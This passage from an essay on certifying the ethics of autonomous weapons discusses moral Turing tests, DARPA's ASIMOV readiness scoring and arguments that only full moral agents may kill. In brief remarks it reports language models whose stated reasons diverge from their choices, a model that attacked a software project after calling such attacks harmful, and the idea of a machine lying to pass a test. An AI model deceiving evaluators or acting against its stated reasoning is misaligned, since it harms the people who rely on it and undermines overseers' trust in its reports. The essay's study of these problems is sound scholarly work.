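Before handing a lethal decision to software, an army would need to know whether the software's moral judgments were good enough. Colin Allen, who later developed functional morality with Wallach, suggested a way to test this in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), written with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. They adapted Turing's test of whether a computer can pass as human in a typed conversation. A moral Turing test compares a machine's answer with what a person said or did, so nobody first has to agree on a checklist for scoring answers, as they do for benchmarks such as MoReBench.

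### Conversations, actions and comparisons

Allen, Varner and Zinser described three versions of the moral Turing test. In one, the conversation test, judges question a person and a machine only about morality. If the judges can't pick out the machine more often than they would by guessing, the machine counts as a moral agent.

A moral Turing test may reward a machine merely for talking well about morality. The philosopher Antipov (2025) reports in a Russian survey of such tests that the three proposers saw this problem themselves. Testing an agent's reasoning suits theories like Kant's, which tie an act's moral worth to the reasons behind it, but suits other theories less well. A commenter on the online post *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest*, which quotes the proposal, pointed out that a psychopath could pass. The same commenter thought a decent machine could fail by saying something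 controversial, for example if religious judges marked it down for atheism.

The paired-action test uses actions instead of conversation. Judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with every clue to their identity removed, and again try to spot the machine. Suppose the descriptions cover how a drone and several human pilots handled the convoy. The drone always waited for the taxi to leave, but no pilot did so every time. The judges would soon identify the drone, and it would fail the test because it behaved better than the pilots. Allen, Varner and Zinser concluded that being distinguishable from a human was the wrong criterion.

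In the comparative moral Turing test, judges decide which of two agents, a machine and a person, acted less morally. The machine passes unless they choose it significantly more often than the person, so behaving too well no longer counts against it. The standard may still be too low, since a machine could pass while being as fallible as a person.

The comparative test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because with few comparisons even a bad machine may not do *significantly* worse. Suppose a drone and a pilot were equally moral and the judges chose between them at random. The drone would still come out worse in at least eight of ten comparisons about 5.5 per cent of the time:

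(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055

A drone would pass at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold even if judges thought it worse than the human pilot in eight cases out of ten. An army could avoid this by running many more comparisons, or by making the drone's supporters prove that it was at least as good as the pilot.

### Judging the machine's reasons

Moor preferred to judge a robot mainly by its justifications, since sensible people disagree about verdicts. If the justifications were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, we could conclude by induction that the robot was competent in the area tested. According to Antipov, Moor later proposed an "ethical competence test", which avoids paradoxes and yes-or-no choices and grades answers on a scale.

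Assessing competence one area at a time makes sense for weapons. An anti-missile gun that had proved reliable at sea would have to be assessed again for use in a town. Persuasiveness is a riskier standard, because some language models' stated reasons match their choices poorly. Moor accepted that a machine's design could also be important evidence, but thought that people could best judge its overall competence from the intentional stance.

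### A military version

Anne Gerdes, who works on robot ethics at the University of Southern Denmark, has proposed a Moral Military Turing Test for lethal robots. *Issues in robot ethics* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) sets out the standard behind it. The paper argues that robots should outperform people, because we would want them to follow the ethical standards we gave them without getting distracted. By that standard, a lethal robot would have to act more morally than soldiers, without fail, in every battlefield situation in the test.

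Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also consider what such a robot would have to work out. They start from the logician Arthur Prior, who thought we could automatically infer our obligation from a complete description of the situation and the relevant moral rules. The robot must also reason about time. In their simplified model, an agent can bring about either of two situations, each of which can develop in two ways. For the convoy drone, the four possible courses of events might be:

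- it attacks now, and the taxi driver survives;
- it attacks now, and the taxi driver dies;
- it waits, the taxi leaves, and it destroys the convoy;
- it waits, the convoy escapes, and its rockets hit a village.

The drone needs a procedure for evaluating these, and it can use only what its description of the situation contains. Nobody can make that description complete, so engineers have to restrict the robot to a limited domain, place and time. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that people will probably always be able to find special cases where the robot fails outside the context it was built for.

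Gerdes used the military test mainly to discuss how to program such a robot. Gerdes found a mixture of encoded moral theory and learning promising, but doubted that a computer could have practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for knowing what a particular situation calls for. Passing the test also would not settle who is responsible for a killing. Gerdes allowed that people and machines might share responsibility in some civilian settings, but argued that in war we must be able to hold individuals responsible, out of respect for the dignity of the victims.

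### What people thought of the machines' answers

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of the moral Turing test, more than twenty years after it was proposed. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts, ranging from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong, and kept the best answer for each. GPT-4, a leading model of the time, answered the same questions in no more than 600 characters. Then 286 American adults compared the answers in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

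They rated GPT-4 higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, intelligence and trustworthiness, and found no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Overall scores ran from −10, for someone who chose GPT-4 every time, to +10, for someone who always chose the student. The median was −1.4, so raters typically chose GPT-4 only one or two more times than they chose the student.

Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The share who got it right ranged from 58 to 82 per cent across the ten questions, and was clearly above chance on nine of them. GPT-4 had passed the comparative test but failed the identification test. Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared that a good machine might do much the same.

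Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, but about 70 per cent of participants mentioned word choice, and as many mentioned length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, also attributes the high ratings to style. The questions were also easy. Every act broke a moral rule or a social convention, and most people already understand why an act such as armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly judging how well each answer explained the reason.

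Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder test in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), comparing GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American, urged caution about such findings because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. If experts can't agree on the right answer, a high rating mostly shows that the raters liked the advice.

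A later experiment separated judges' opinions of an answer from their guesses about who wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 230 people guessed the source of each answer, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when distinguishing people's answers from the older version's, and 71 per cent of the time when distinguishing them from the newer version's.

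The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older version's answers and add spelling mistakes while keeping the meaning. For the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, detection fell below 60 per cent. A machine can therefore do better on an identification test by giving shorter, misspelled answers, even if its moral judgements stay the same.

In those personal dilemmas, people agreed more with the machines' answers than with the human ones, at least for the newer version. But across the whole experiment, they agreed less with answers they *believed* a machine had written. They also took words such as "save" and "lives" as signs of a machine, although these models were no more likely than people to favor sacrificing one person for several. A military board comparing a drone's strikes with a pilot's would have to judge them without knowing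 which were which, or it might rate the drone's strikes lower simply because a machine carried them out.

The models in these experiments are now old, and Garcia and colleagues want others to repeat the work with newer ones. A high correlation between model and human judgments can also mislead. *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (Ohio State University, 2026) describes a study in which two models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the real ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 cases. A weapon that ranked harms correctly but misjudged their size would misjudge proportionality, which depends on how bad a harm is compared with the military gain.

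### Arnold and Scheutz against imitation

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that moral Turing tests have the wrong foundation. As Antipov summarises the objection, any test close enough to Turing's to deserve the name ends up judging moral behaviour by imitation. Arnold and Scheutz thought this made the tests vulnerable to deception, inadequate reasoning, and machines that behave less well than they could.

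Antipov illustrates the problem of deception with a judge who asks, "Are you a machine?" An honest answer would identify the machine, so it might have to lie to pass a test of its morals. Inadequate reasoning is harder to detect. Judges would probably not notice that the drone spared hospitals only because of their white walls and car parks.

The complaint about low standards matters a great deal for weapons. A drone can compare several sensors at once, and it can take a second look without risking the life of a pilot on board. If it copied a frightened pilot who fired too soon, it would be a worse weapon than it needed to be, even though the imitation was perfect. The comparative test removes the need to imitate, but a drone could still pass by being no worse than the pilot, even if a small change to its software would have saved the taxi driver.

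Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Engineers would design the machine's reasoning to be transparent and accountable, so that inspectors could work out beforehand how it would behave. The governor suits this approach well, because inspectors could check its rules for every combination of facts and prove, as no number of conversations could, that it would never approve a strike predicted to damage a hospital.

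The proof would not show that the rules were good or that the drone could recognise a hospital, and nobody can yet produce such a proof for a language model's moral reasoning. An army would do best to verify whatever fixed limits it can, then compare the weapon's decisions with people's to see whether the results are acceptable.

### The defence

*The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) defends the test as a good sufficiency test, meaning that passing would be enough to show that an AI acts morally, but an AI could fail and still act morally. This answers the objection that a machine could be identified as a machine because it behaves too well.

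Gerdes and Øhrstrøm give what is probably the best argument for accepting a pass in a moral Turing test, which is that behaviour is all we have to judge people by too. We call a woman generous because she acts generously, without examining her brain, so it seems unfair to ask more of a machine.

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written on Turing, objected to Bohn that a cunning programmer or a gullible judge could let a machine pass when it shouldn't. Bohn responded with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Antipov interprets Bohn as claiming there that the test identifies artificial rather than natural morality.

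The comparison with people is partly fair, but we rarely trust anyone because of an examination alone. An officer has usually watched a pilot for years. She also knows that the pilot grew up among people and shares most of their reactions, so she can infer much more from a few good decisions by the pilot than from a few by a drone. A sufficiency test is also useful only if its passes are reliable, and a false pass could put a dangerous weapon into service.

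### Rare cases, hostile opponents and real actions

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that versions of the test measure conversation, while morality is mainly about action. This is a little unfair to the paired-action test, but its judges still only read descriptions of actions that somebody else has written. If a description mentioned only "a stationary vehicle", the judges would not learn about the taxi driver. Removing everything that identifies the machine could also remove facts that matter, such as the pilot's fear of being shot down. After the Claude Mythos 5 incident, testers would also want to watch the real drone, using its own sensors, on a firing range.

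Even good trials would reveal little about rare cases. Suppose a drone completes *n* independent missions without a wrongful attack. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 missions without a wrongful attack, the drone might still attack wrongfully on one mission in every hundred. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 missions without a wrongful attack, assuming that the trials resemble the war. A comparative test would be worse because it counts every comparison equally. A drone that did slightly better than the pilots on 99 missions and bombed a school full of people on the hundredth would pass easily.

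A moral Turing test for a weapon would also have to account for enemies who keep looking for weaknesses. A judge in a live conversation can improvise and set traps, but a judge who only reads written answers or descriptions can't. Testers would need people to play the enemy, fake surrenders, unroll painted red crosses and try again after each failure. A pass would then show that the drone could withstand the tricks those people had thought of, but real enemy soldiers would have more time and a stronger motive to find others.

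### What grade a pass could establish

Whether a machine meets Moor's explicit grade depends on how it reaches its decisions, which the judges don't see. They could learn more by using unfamiliar, slightly altered cases, as Haas and colleagues recommend. If a drone kept adjusting its decisions sensibly, they would have some reason to call it an explicit agent, but only for the kinds of decision they had tested.

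No test result could show that a machine has reached the top grade of moral agency. Véliz's moral zombies would pass every version of the test without feeling anything. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm hold that a genuine ethical decision-maker must also be free to put its own interests before morality, and that a robot could pass without this freedom. These objections would trouble Floridi and Sanders less, because their imaginary footage of the carers H and W already works much like the paired-action test. Robert Sparrow's *The Turing triage test* is about a different question, whether a machine has the moral standing of a person.

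Antipov concludes that passing a moral Turing test can demonstrate ethical safety but not moral agency in the human sense. For a weapon, even a claim of safety is too broad unless the testers specify where the weapon would be used and against whom.

### Good soldiers, average soldiers or lawyers

A weapon's result also depends on whom the judges compare it with. Aharoni's team used the best of 68 students, and Moor had good decision-makers in mind. An army might choose average soldiers, since those are the people the drone would replace. If the only aim is to reduce wrongful deaths, beating the average is progress. But that average includes soldiers who shoot prisoners, and an unlawful attack is still unlawful if a typical soldier would have made it.

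Military lawyers know the rules better than pilots do and would be a good comparison on whether the convoy is a lawful target. But they usually have more time than a pilot, and legal training gives them no special authority on whether a lawful attack ought to go ahead. A drone could match their legal judgments every time without ever holding fire out of honour.

Experienced commanders whose judgment their colleagues respect seem the best choice for the panel. They should work from the drone's own sensor picture and under the same time limit. They would sometimes disagree, perhaps about the taxi driver, so the testers could accept any decision that a reasonable share of the panel would defend. Where the whole panel agreed, for instance that nobody should bomb the convoy with a full bus beside it, a single wrong decision should fail the drone whatever its other scores. Armies already hold pilots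 to this standard, and an otherwise excellent record does not excuse one who murders a prisoner.

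## Certifying a weapon's ethical readiness

A panel of commanders could judge a few hundred of a drone's decisions, but an army that buys thousands of weapons and keeps updating their software would want a quicker method, with results officers could look up before a mission. DARPA, the American defence department's agency for high-risk research, has been paying contractors to find out whether they can score a weapon's ethical fitness.

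### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

In its January 2024 call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, DARPA wanted to measure how ethically difficult a particular use of a weapon is and how ready the weapon is for that use. Attacking tanks beside a hospital, for example, is more ethically difficult than attacking them in an empty desert.

The model was the technology readiness level, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use. DARPA proposed similar "autonomy readiness levels" for each of the defence department's five principles for AI. Roughly, AI should be:

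- responsible: people exercise care and judgment in using it;
- equitable: developers take steps to reduce unintended bias;
- traceable: people can understand and audit how it works;
- reliable: it has defined uses, and testers have shown that it is safe and effective in them;
- governable: people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

The programme builds no weapons, and DARPA said it was not trying to create a formal standard, though later programmes might. The plan has two twelve-month phases, the second optional. Contractors first build a benchmark and a simulator to run it in, then refine both with harder cases, such as enemies who fake protected status, and with some data from real sensors.

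DARPA judges the benchmarks themselves partly on coverage and repeatability. Coverage is the share of test situations that a benchmark can score correctly. Repeatability is how often it still gives the right level when testers alter a situation slightly. The first-phase targets are 80 per cent for coverage and 68 per cent for repeatability, and both rise to 95 per cent in the second phase.

DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Space Daily reported that CoVar promised a "mathematics of ethics". The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, was more cautious and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

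### A drone that noticed bystanders and ignored them

Two years later, DARPA does not appear to have announced final results, a cancellation or a successor, and its *ASIMOV* page still describes the work in the future tense. The most detailed trial so far is in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had DARPA funding, and several of them work at Kitware, which says it has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024). *REBAR* doesn't name the programme, but it uses the same readiness levels and principles.

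Diller and colleagues tested the software of a small drone that searched a simulated area for targets such as a mobile radar. They broke the five principles down into 135 things that the simulator could check, and generated 215 versions of the mission, varying factors such as how many civilians were around and how close they were. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders close by, even in easy versions, a fault that a test of recognition alone would have missed. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

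The scoring method can give a drone a higher score for failing a check. Each check has a difficulty out of 100, and a drone that passes earns roughly that many points. The overall score for a run is the lowest score among the checks the drone passed, and a separate confidence figure records the share of checks it passed. In the worked example, the three checks have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. A drone that passes all of them scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. A drone that fails only the easiest one scores 50 with about 67 per cent confidence, so an officer who looked only at the score would choose it over the drone that passed all three.

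### From one claim to many observations

Arkin and colleagues, two of whom work at Lockheed Martin, have a different scheme. They start with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove that directly, so they replace it with claims that the weapon satisfies each of the five principles, and keep dividing those until they reach claims that a tester can check by observation. Safety engineers call this kind of structured argument an assurance case. For the convoy drone, part of it might run:

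1. The drone acts ethically.
2. It acts responsibly.
3. It takes due care when civilians are near a target.
4. It estimates who is inside the blast area before releasing a weapon.
5. In this simulated run, it recorded the taxi, and a possible occupant, before releasing the bomb.

The tester can check the last line against the drone's log. This requires access to both the software's final decision and its intermediate steps, which are exposed through what DARPA calls test ports. Such checking comes close to the verification Arnold and Scheutz wanted. However, the observations support the top claim only if the claims in between leave nothing out. If those claims omitted mourners, as the governor's rules did, a drone that bombed a funeral could still pass every check.

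The final readiness level depends on three components. Before any simulation, testers score the ethical difficulty of the use and the weapon's ethical capability. They judge capability from documents about the weapon's design, functions and past testing. The third, ethical activity, is how the weapon behaves in many simulated variants of the mission, so it can differ from run to run. Arkin and colleagues do not give a formula for combining the three.

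For each principle, the weapon receives a number and may also receive letters. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the legal minimum, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters, which are unranked, record conduct beyond what the law requires: A for double intention, B for honour, C for "jus ad bellum assurance", and D for an ability to reason about context that could help soldiers with difficult choices.

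The C is puzzling because *jus ad bellum* concerns whether a state is right to go to war, which no convoy drone could ensure. The paper lists *jus post bellum*, the effects on the population after the war, among its considerations beyond the law, so the C may be a slip for that.

### A score for the convoy drone

The scores and results below are invented. Suppose each whole number above 1 stands for a further 10 per cent improvement, and the use is a daylight attack on a small convoy in the second kill zone, with civilians nearby and a working radio link.

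| Principle | Score | What testers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 3A | Expected civilian deaths were 20 per cent below the lawyer's limit, and the drone often waited for the taxi to leave although the law did not require it |
| Equitable | 1 | It recognised local civilian vehicles just well enough |
| Traceable | 2 | Inspectors could reconstruct 10 per cent more of its decisions than the minimum |
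| Reliable | 1 | Its error rate was just within the limit |
| Governable | 1 | It broke off attacks quickly enough when an operator told it to |

The commander may lawfully send this drone against a small convoy here. It will probably take more care over the taxi driver than the law requires, and its records should be good enough for an inquiry. But its recognition of local vehicles is barely adequate, so she might want a person to check its identifications. Because the drone has no B, she can't rely on it to refrain from a lawful but dishonourable attack. Because it has no D, it is unlikely to help her if the convoy's guards turn out to be children.

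### A weapon in a use

If the army moved the same drone to a city where a lawyer considered such attacks illegal, its first score would fall to 0 even though its software hadn't changed. The score therefore doesn't measure the drone's degree of moral agency. The missile gun could score high at sea with fixed limits and no moral reasoning, while a much more sophisticated drone scored 1 in a crowded town.

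Capability is closer to a grade of agency, because testers look at how the weapon works, and a weapon that earned a D would probably have to be something like an explicit ethical agent. But a drone could earn an A by following a simple rule to wait for civilian vehicles to leave. Weapons get credit under the scheme for what they do in a given place, whatever grade of agency produces that behavior.

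This is mostly an advantage for a commander, who needs to know whether the drone is fit for a particular mission. It doesn't help someone who thinks only a full ethical agent may decide to kill, because no combination of numbers and letters would show that a weapon is one.

### What a simulator can cover

DARPA expected its benchmarks to handle more than 100 conditions, chosen by the people who would use them. Coverage is therefore the share of *listed* conditions that a benchmark can score. With exactly 100 listed, the second-phase target would let a benchmark miss five. A situation that nobody listed, such as the civilian drone carrying blood, would not lower the coverage figure.

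Repeatability has a similar weakness. DARPA counts how often a benchmark returns the *correct* level, so the correct level must already be known. That is easy for the vehicles' location, but proportionality often has no agreed answer, so a benchmark could reach 95 per cent by consistently matching one lawyer's opinion.

Simulation makes it feasible to run the tens of thousands of missions needed to rule out rare errors, but these missions measure the weapon's error rate only in simulation. DARPA concedes that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up, but replies that ASIMOV is about how weapons reason, not how well they recognise objects. That is a fair way to divide up research, but the two are hard to separate in the convoy case, because a drone that mistakes the taxi for a shed will apply its reasoning to the wrong object, however sound that reasoning is.

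Diller and colleagues add that their simulator cannot show whether a drone's physical off-switch works or how well the drone withstands physical tampering. Their difficulty score can also mislead, because it uses only the easiest factor in each run. In their sample table, a flight through the thickest fog with no rain would score 10 out of 100 for difficulty. This stops a drone from getting credit for difficulty it didn't fully face, but it also makes a failure in fog look like a failure in good weather.

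### Twenty per cent better than legal

One lawful attack cannot be 20 per cent more lawful than another, so the percentage must measure something else, probably a different thing for each principle. It might measure civilian deaths under "responsible" and the completeness of a log under "traceable". If so, a score of 3 for good records should not make up for a 1 in reliability.

Even within one principle, a percentage doesn't show how civilian deaths were spread across attacks, which can matter most. Suppose the lawyer would accept ten civilian deaths across 1,000 simulated missions. A drone that caused eight would score 20 per cent better, whether it killed one bystander in each of eight strikes that most commanders would defend or a family of eight in a single strike that nobody would defend. The law judges each attack separately, so it would treat these two records very differently.

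Arkin and colleagues apply the score of 0 to a proposed use but do not explain what should happen if one simulated run in 1,000 ends in an unlawful attack. Testers would first have to separate crimes from honest mistakes, which the law tolerates in soldiers who have taken proper care. They should then report any attack that no careful soldier would have made next to the score, however good the average is.

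### When the letters conflict

A drone might show honour by warning a convoy's crew and letting them surrender before it fires. If the crew ran into the apartment building instead, the warning would have endangered the families there, whom double intention requires the attacker to protect. Engineers might have to give up some of B to get A. The letters don't show how much of B they gave up, or whether a drone rated 1A is a better choice than one rated 2 with no letter.

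Adding everything up would not avoid the problem, as an example in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* shows. Its researchers, from the University of New South Wales, rate two hypothetical scenarios by how suitable they are for an autonomous weapon. They add a value for protecting one's own forces, *F*, to one for proportionality, *P*, after multiplying each by a weight:

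total = *w₁F* + *w₂P*

The first scenario has average values of 15 and 4, and the second has 8 and 10. The first scores higher with weights of 0.54 and 0.46 (9.94 to 8.92), but the second scores higher with weights of 0.07 and 0.93 (9.86 to 4.77).

The researchers based the first pair of weights entirely on how much the values varied in simulation, and the second on how that variation compared with an expert's expectations. They used variation because an attribute that hardly changes doesn't help anyone choose between options. By that reasoning, casualties would count for less if they were high in every scenario. This weighting may help a computer search for informative tests, but it would be a bad way to decide how much a taxi driver's life matters.

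### Updates after the certificate

A score applies only to the version of the software that testers examined. If engineers later retrain the drone to recognise a new enemy truck, it may get better at recognising trucks but worse at spotting taxis, and the old certificate would not reflect this. The same problem arises with a drone that learns between missions. The army could freeze the software or repeat the tests after every change, and the low cost of repeating tests in simulators is one of the best arguments for using them. The army should also retest the drone when the rules of engagement or the size of the kill zone changes, because the drone will then be used differently.

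Armies may not want to wait for a weapon to be certified. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst, who said in May 2026 that the US defence department was adding AI targeting at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Breaking Defense reported that the deputy defence secretary can waive most of the directive's senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

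### Who decides what counts as a 1

The lawyer who defines the legal minimum works for the armed forces that want the weapon. DARPA set up an outside group to consider ethical, legal and social questions for its ASIMOV program, but the group only advises.

The department also chose the five principles, and its leaders can change them. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled a university grant, saying, "I need lethal machine learning models, not equitable machine learning models", according to Defense and Munitions. If the department dropped "equitable" from the list, a drone that kept mistaking local farmers for fighters could lose its worst score without improving. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment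 over the use of force.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation that would write the existing review into law and specify criteria for testing. Such laws would make it harder to skip the tests or quietly lower the standard, though someone would still have to decide how much care is enough. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) objects to asking only what would make weapons legally compliant. This objection raises the separate question of whether a certificate makes delegated killing legitimate.

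### Certifying weapons instead of controlling each strike

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed a larger role for certification. Cummings thinks the "meaningful human control" that campaigners often demand over each strike is frequently an illusion, because people under time pressure overlook information and make mistakes. In 1994, for example, American fighter pilots mistook two American helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

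Cummings proposed two certifications. First, senior decision-makers, who have time and legal advice, would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Second, the weapon's makers and the armed service that buys it would have to prove that it can identify and attack such targets better than people could in similar circumstances, while adapting to events and obeying the rules of engagement. Cummings argued that cruise missiles already met this standard against buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets, but that no weapon relying on machine learning met it against moving ones. If one ever did, Cummings argued, commanders would be obliged to use it.

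Arkin's scheme starts from a legal minimum and gives credit for conduct beyond it, whereas Cummings's starts from human performance. Cummings's standard is easier to explain to the public, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapon or profit from it. Cummings would also end the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents in battle. But the standard, like a moral Turing test, depends on which people the weapon has to outperform. Cummings also admitted that engineers did not yet know how to test such systems for errors, and ASIMOV is partly an attempt to work out how.

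Certifying the weapon also doesn't prevent a mistake in the first step. In 1999, American planners trying to hit a Yugoslav warehouse used the wrong coordinates, and an aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. A certified weapon given the same coordinates would also have hit the embassy.

In the convoy case, a commander could certify small enemy convoys as targets, and testers could certify that the drone recognises them, without anyone deciding what to do about the taxi. Cummings's requirement to adapt to events would cover the taxi only if the certifiers specified how much risk to bystanders the drone may accept, and they would then have made that judgment in advance for every taxi.

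A person controlling a strike might notice something no tester imagined. This advantage is small when a mortar shell will land in seconds and much larger when a drone can circle for ten minutes. Cummings presents certification as a replacement for human control of each strike, but an army could require both wherever there is time. The drone would refer the decision about the taxi to an operator and, if the link was down, attack only if its certificate covered attacks with civilians that close to the target.

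## The case that only a full ethical agent may decide to kill

Some philosophers would object to letting a drone choose whom to kill even if it passed every certification test and outperformed experienced pilots. They think the choice requires moral judgment, the ability to act on moral reasons, or an understanding of what a human life is worth. They don't use Moor's terms, but only a full ethical agent would clearly have all of these.

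Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never remove. This ruled out complaints about poor target recognition, since better sensors may fix that. They also hoped to avoid objections that would count equally against driverless cars. They settled on one argument about moral judgment and another about acting for the right reasons.

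### Moral judgment and written codes

The argument about judgment goes roughly like this:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgment.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
3. Machines can only follow codes.
4. Therefore machines cannot make the judgments that killing requires.

Even decisions to kill that seem to need very little judgment still need some. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, opposes autonomous weapons but accepts that they might work well in places such as the deep sea, where a submarine hunter would meet few civilians. In a carefully chosen zone, an army might be justified in destroying every military object. But a warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew struggling to keep it afloat, is no longer a threat, and on radar it may look just like a working one.

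An army could have the machine refer hard cases to an operator. Sparrow replies that recognising a hard case takes as much moral judgment as resolving it. That is true of subtle cases, but a crude rule could still help. A drone would need no judgment to call its operator whenever any civilian vehicle was within 300 metres. But it would call very often, and Sparrow points out that a weapon that depends on such calls loses much of its military advantage.

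The claim that nobody can codify moral judgment comes partly from McDowell, on whom Graff also relied, and partly from Jonathan Dancy, who thinks moral judgment always responds to the particular case and doesn't use general principles. Many philosophers do believe in moral principles, but Purves and colleagues reply that even these philosophers usually think applying a principle takes judgment. John Stuart Mill wrote that people cannot frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties but thought that when they conflict, a person can only study the situation and form an opinion about which matters most. Even with a complete list of the duties owed to the taxi driver and to the village, someone would still have to weigh them.

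This is a good description of how people think, but it doesn't prove that no set of principles could replace that thinking. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) finds the view plausible but much too uncertain to settle what armies may build. Purves and colleagues answer that their claims, if correct, hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", which makes the claims stronger but no more likely to be true.

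### Machines that learn

Purves and colleagues cited Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, to support their claim that machines can only follow codes. Dreyfus argued that a list of explicit instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. His argument applies well to Arkin's governor, but not to a language model, which learns from examples. *Should we stop killer robots?* had already named machine learning as a way around this argument, along with brain emulation (copying the workings of a human brain in a computer).

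A trained network still runs an algorithm, but an algorithm is a "code" only in the programmer's sense of any step-by-step procedure. The network follows such a procedure whenever it multiplies and adds its stored numbers. McDowell meant a list of moral principles, and a language model doesn't work through one. The network's steps contain nothing about morality, but neither does the chemistry of a brain cell. McDowell gave a reason to doubt that anyone could write down good judgment as principles, but that isn't a reason to doubt that a procedure in the programmer's sense could produce it. The argument works only if "code" means the same thing throughout, and under either meaning one of its premises loses most of its support.

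Learning therefore undermines the claim that machines could *never* make moral judgments. It doesn't show that today's models make them well. The model that attacked a software project after calling such attacks harmful is evidence that they don't do so reliably. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against letting statistical inference replace the qualitative judgments that the law of war demands. The warning is about software that advises commanders, but the concern is even greater if nobody reviews the advice.

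As a fallback, Purves and colleagues suggest that moral judgment may require conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to reach reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together. They don't commit themselves to these requirements, but they doubt that a programmed robot could meet any of them. Reflective equilibrium now looks the most achievable for a machine, at least judging by what language models write. If the missing requirement is consciousness, the argument depends on the unsettled dispute about whether moral agency needs a mind, and it no longer matters whether anyone can codify morality.

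### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake that can lead to a wrongful killing: getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun; weighing the facts badly; and deciding correctly but firing a moment too late. Machines may become much better than people at avoiding factual mistakes and slow reactions. *Should we stop killer robots?* compares a hypothetical soldier of sound moral judgment, who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgment but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier.

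The second argument of Purves and colleagues is meant to apply even to a faultless machine:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. Therefore there is something morally wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even if it never attacks the wrong person.

Purves and colleagues' main example is a sociopathic soldier. He obeys the law of war and kills only people he may lawfully kill, but moral considerations play no part in his decisions. It doesn't matter to him that his targets are human beings. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if we were sure he would do what a good soldier would do. Purves and colleagues think a machine should make us uneasy for the same reason. They also discuss a racist soldier, who fights out of hatred for the enemy's race.

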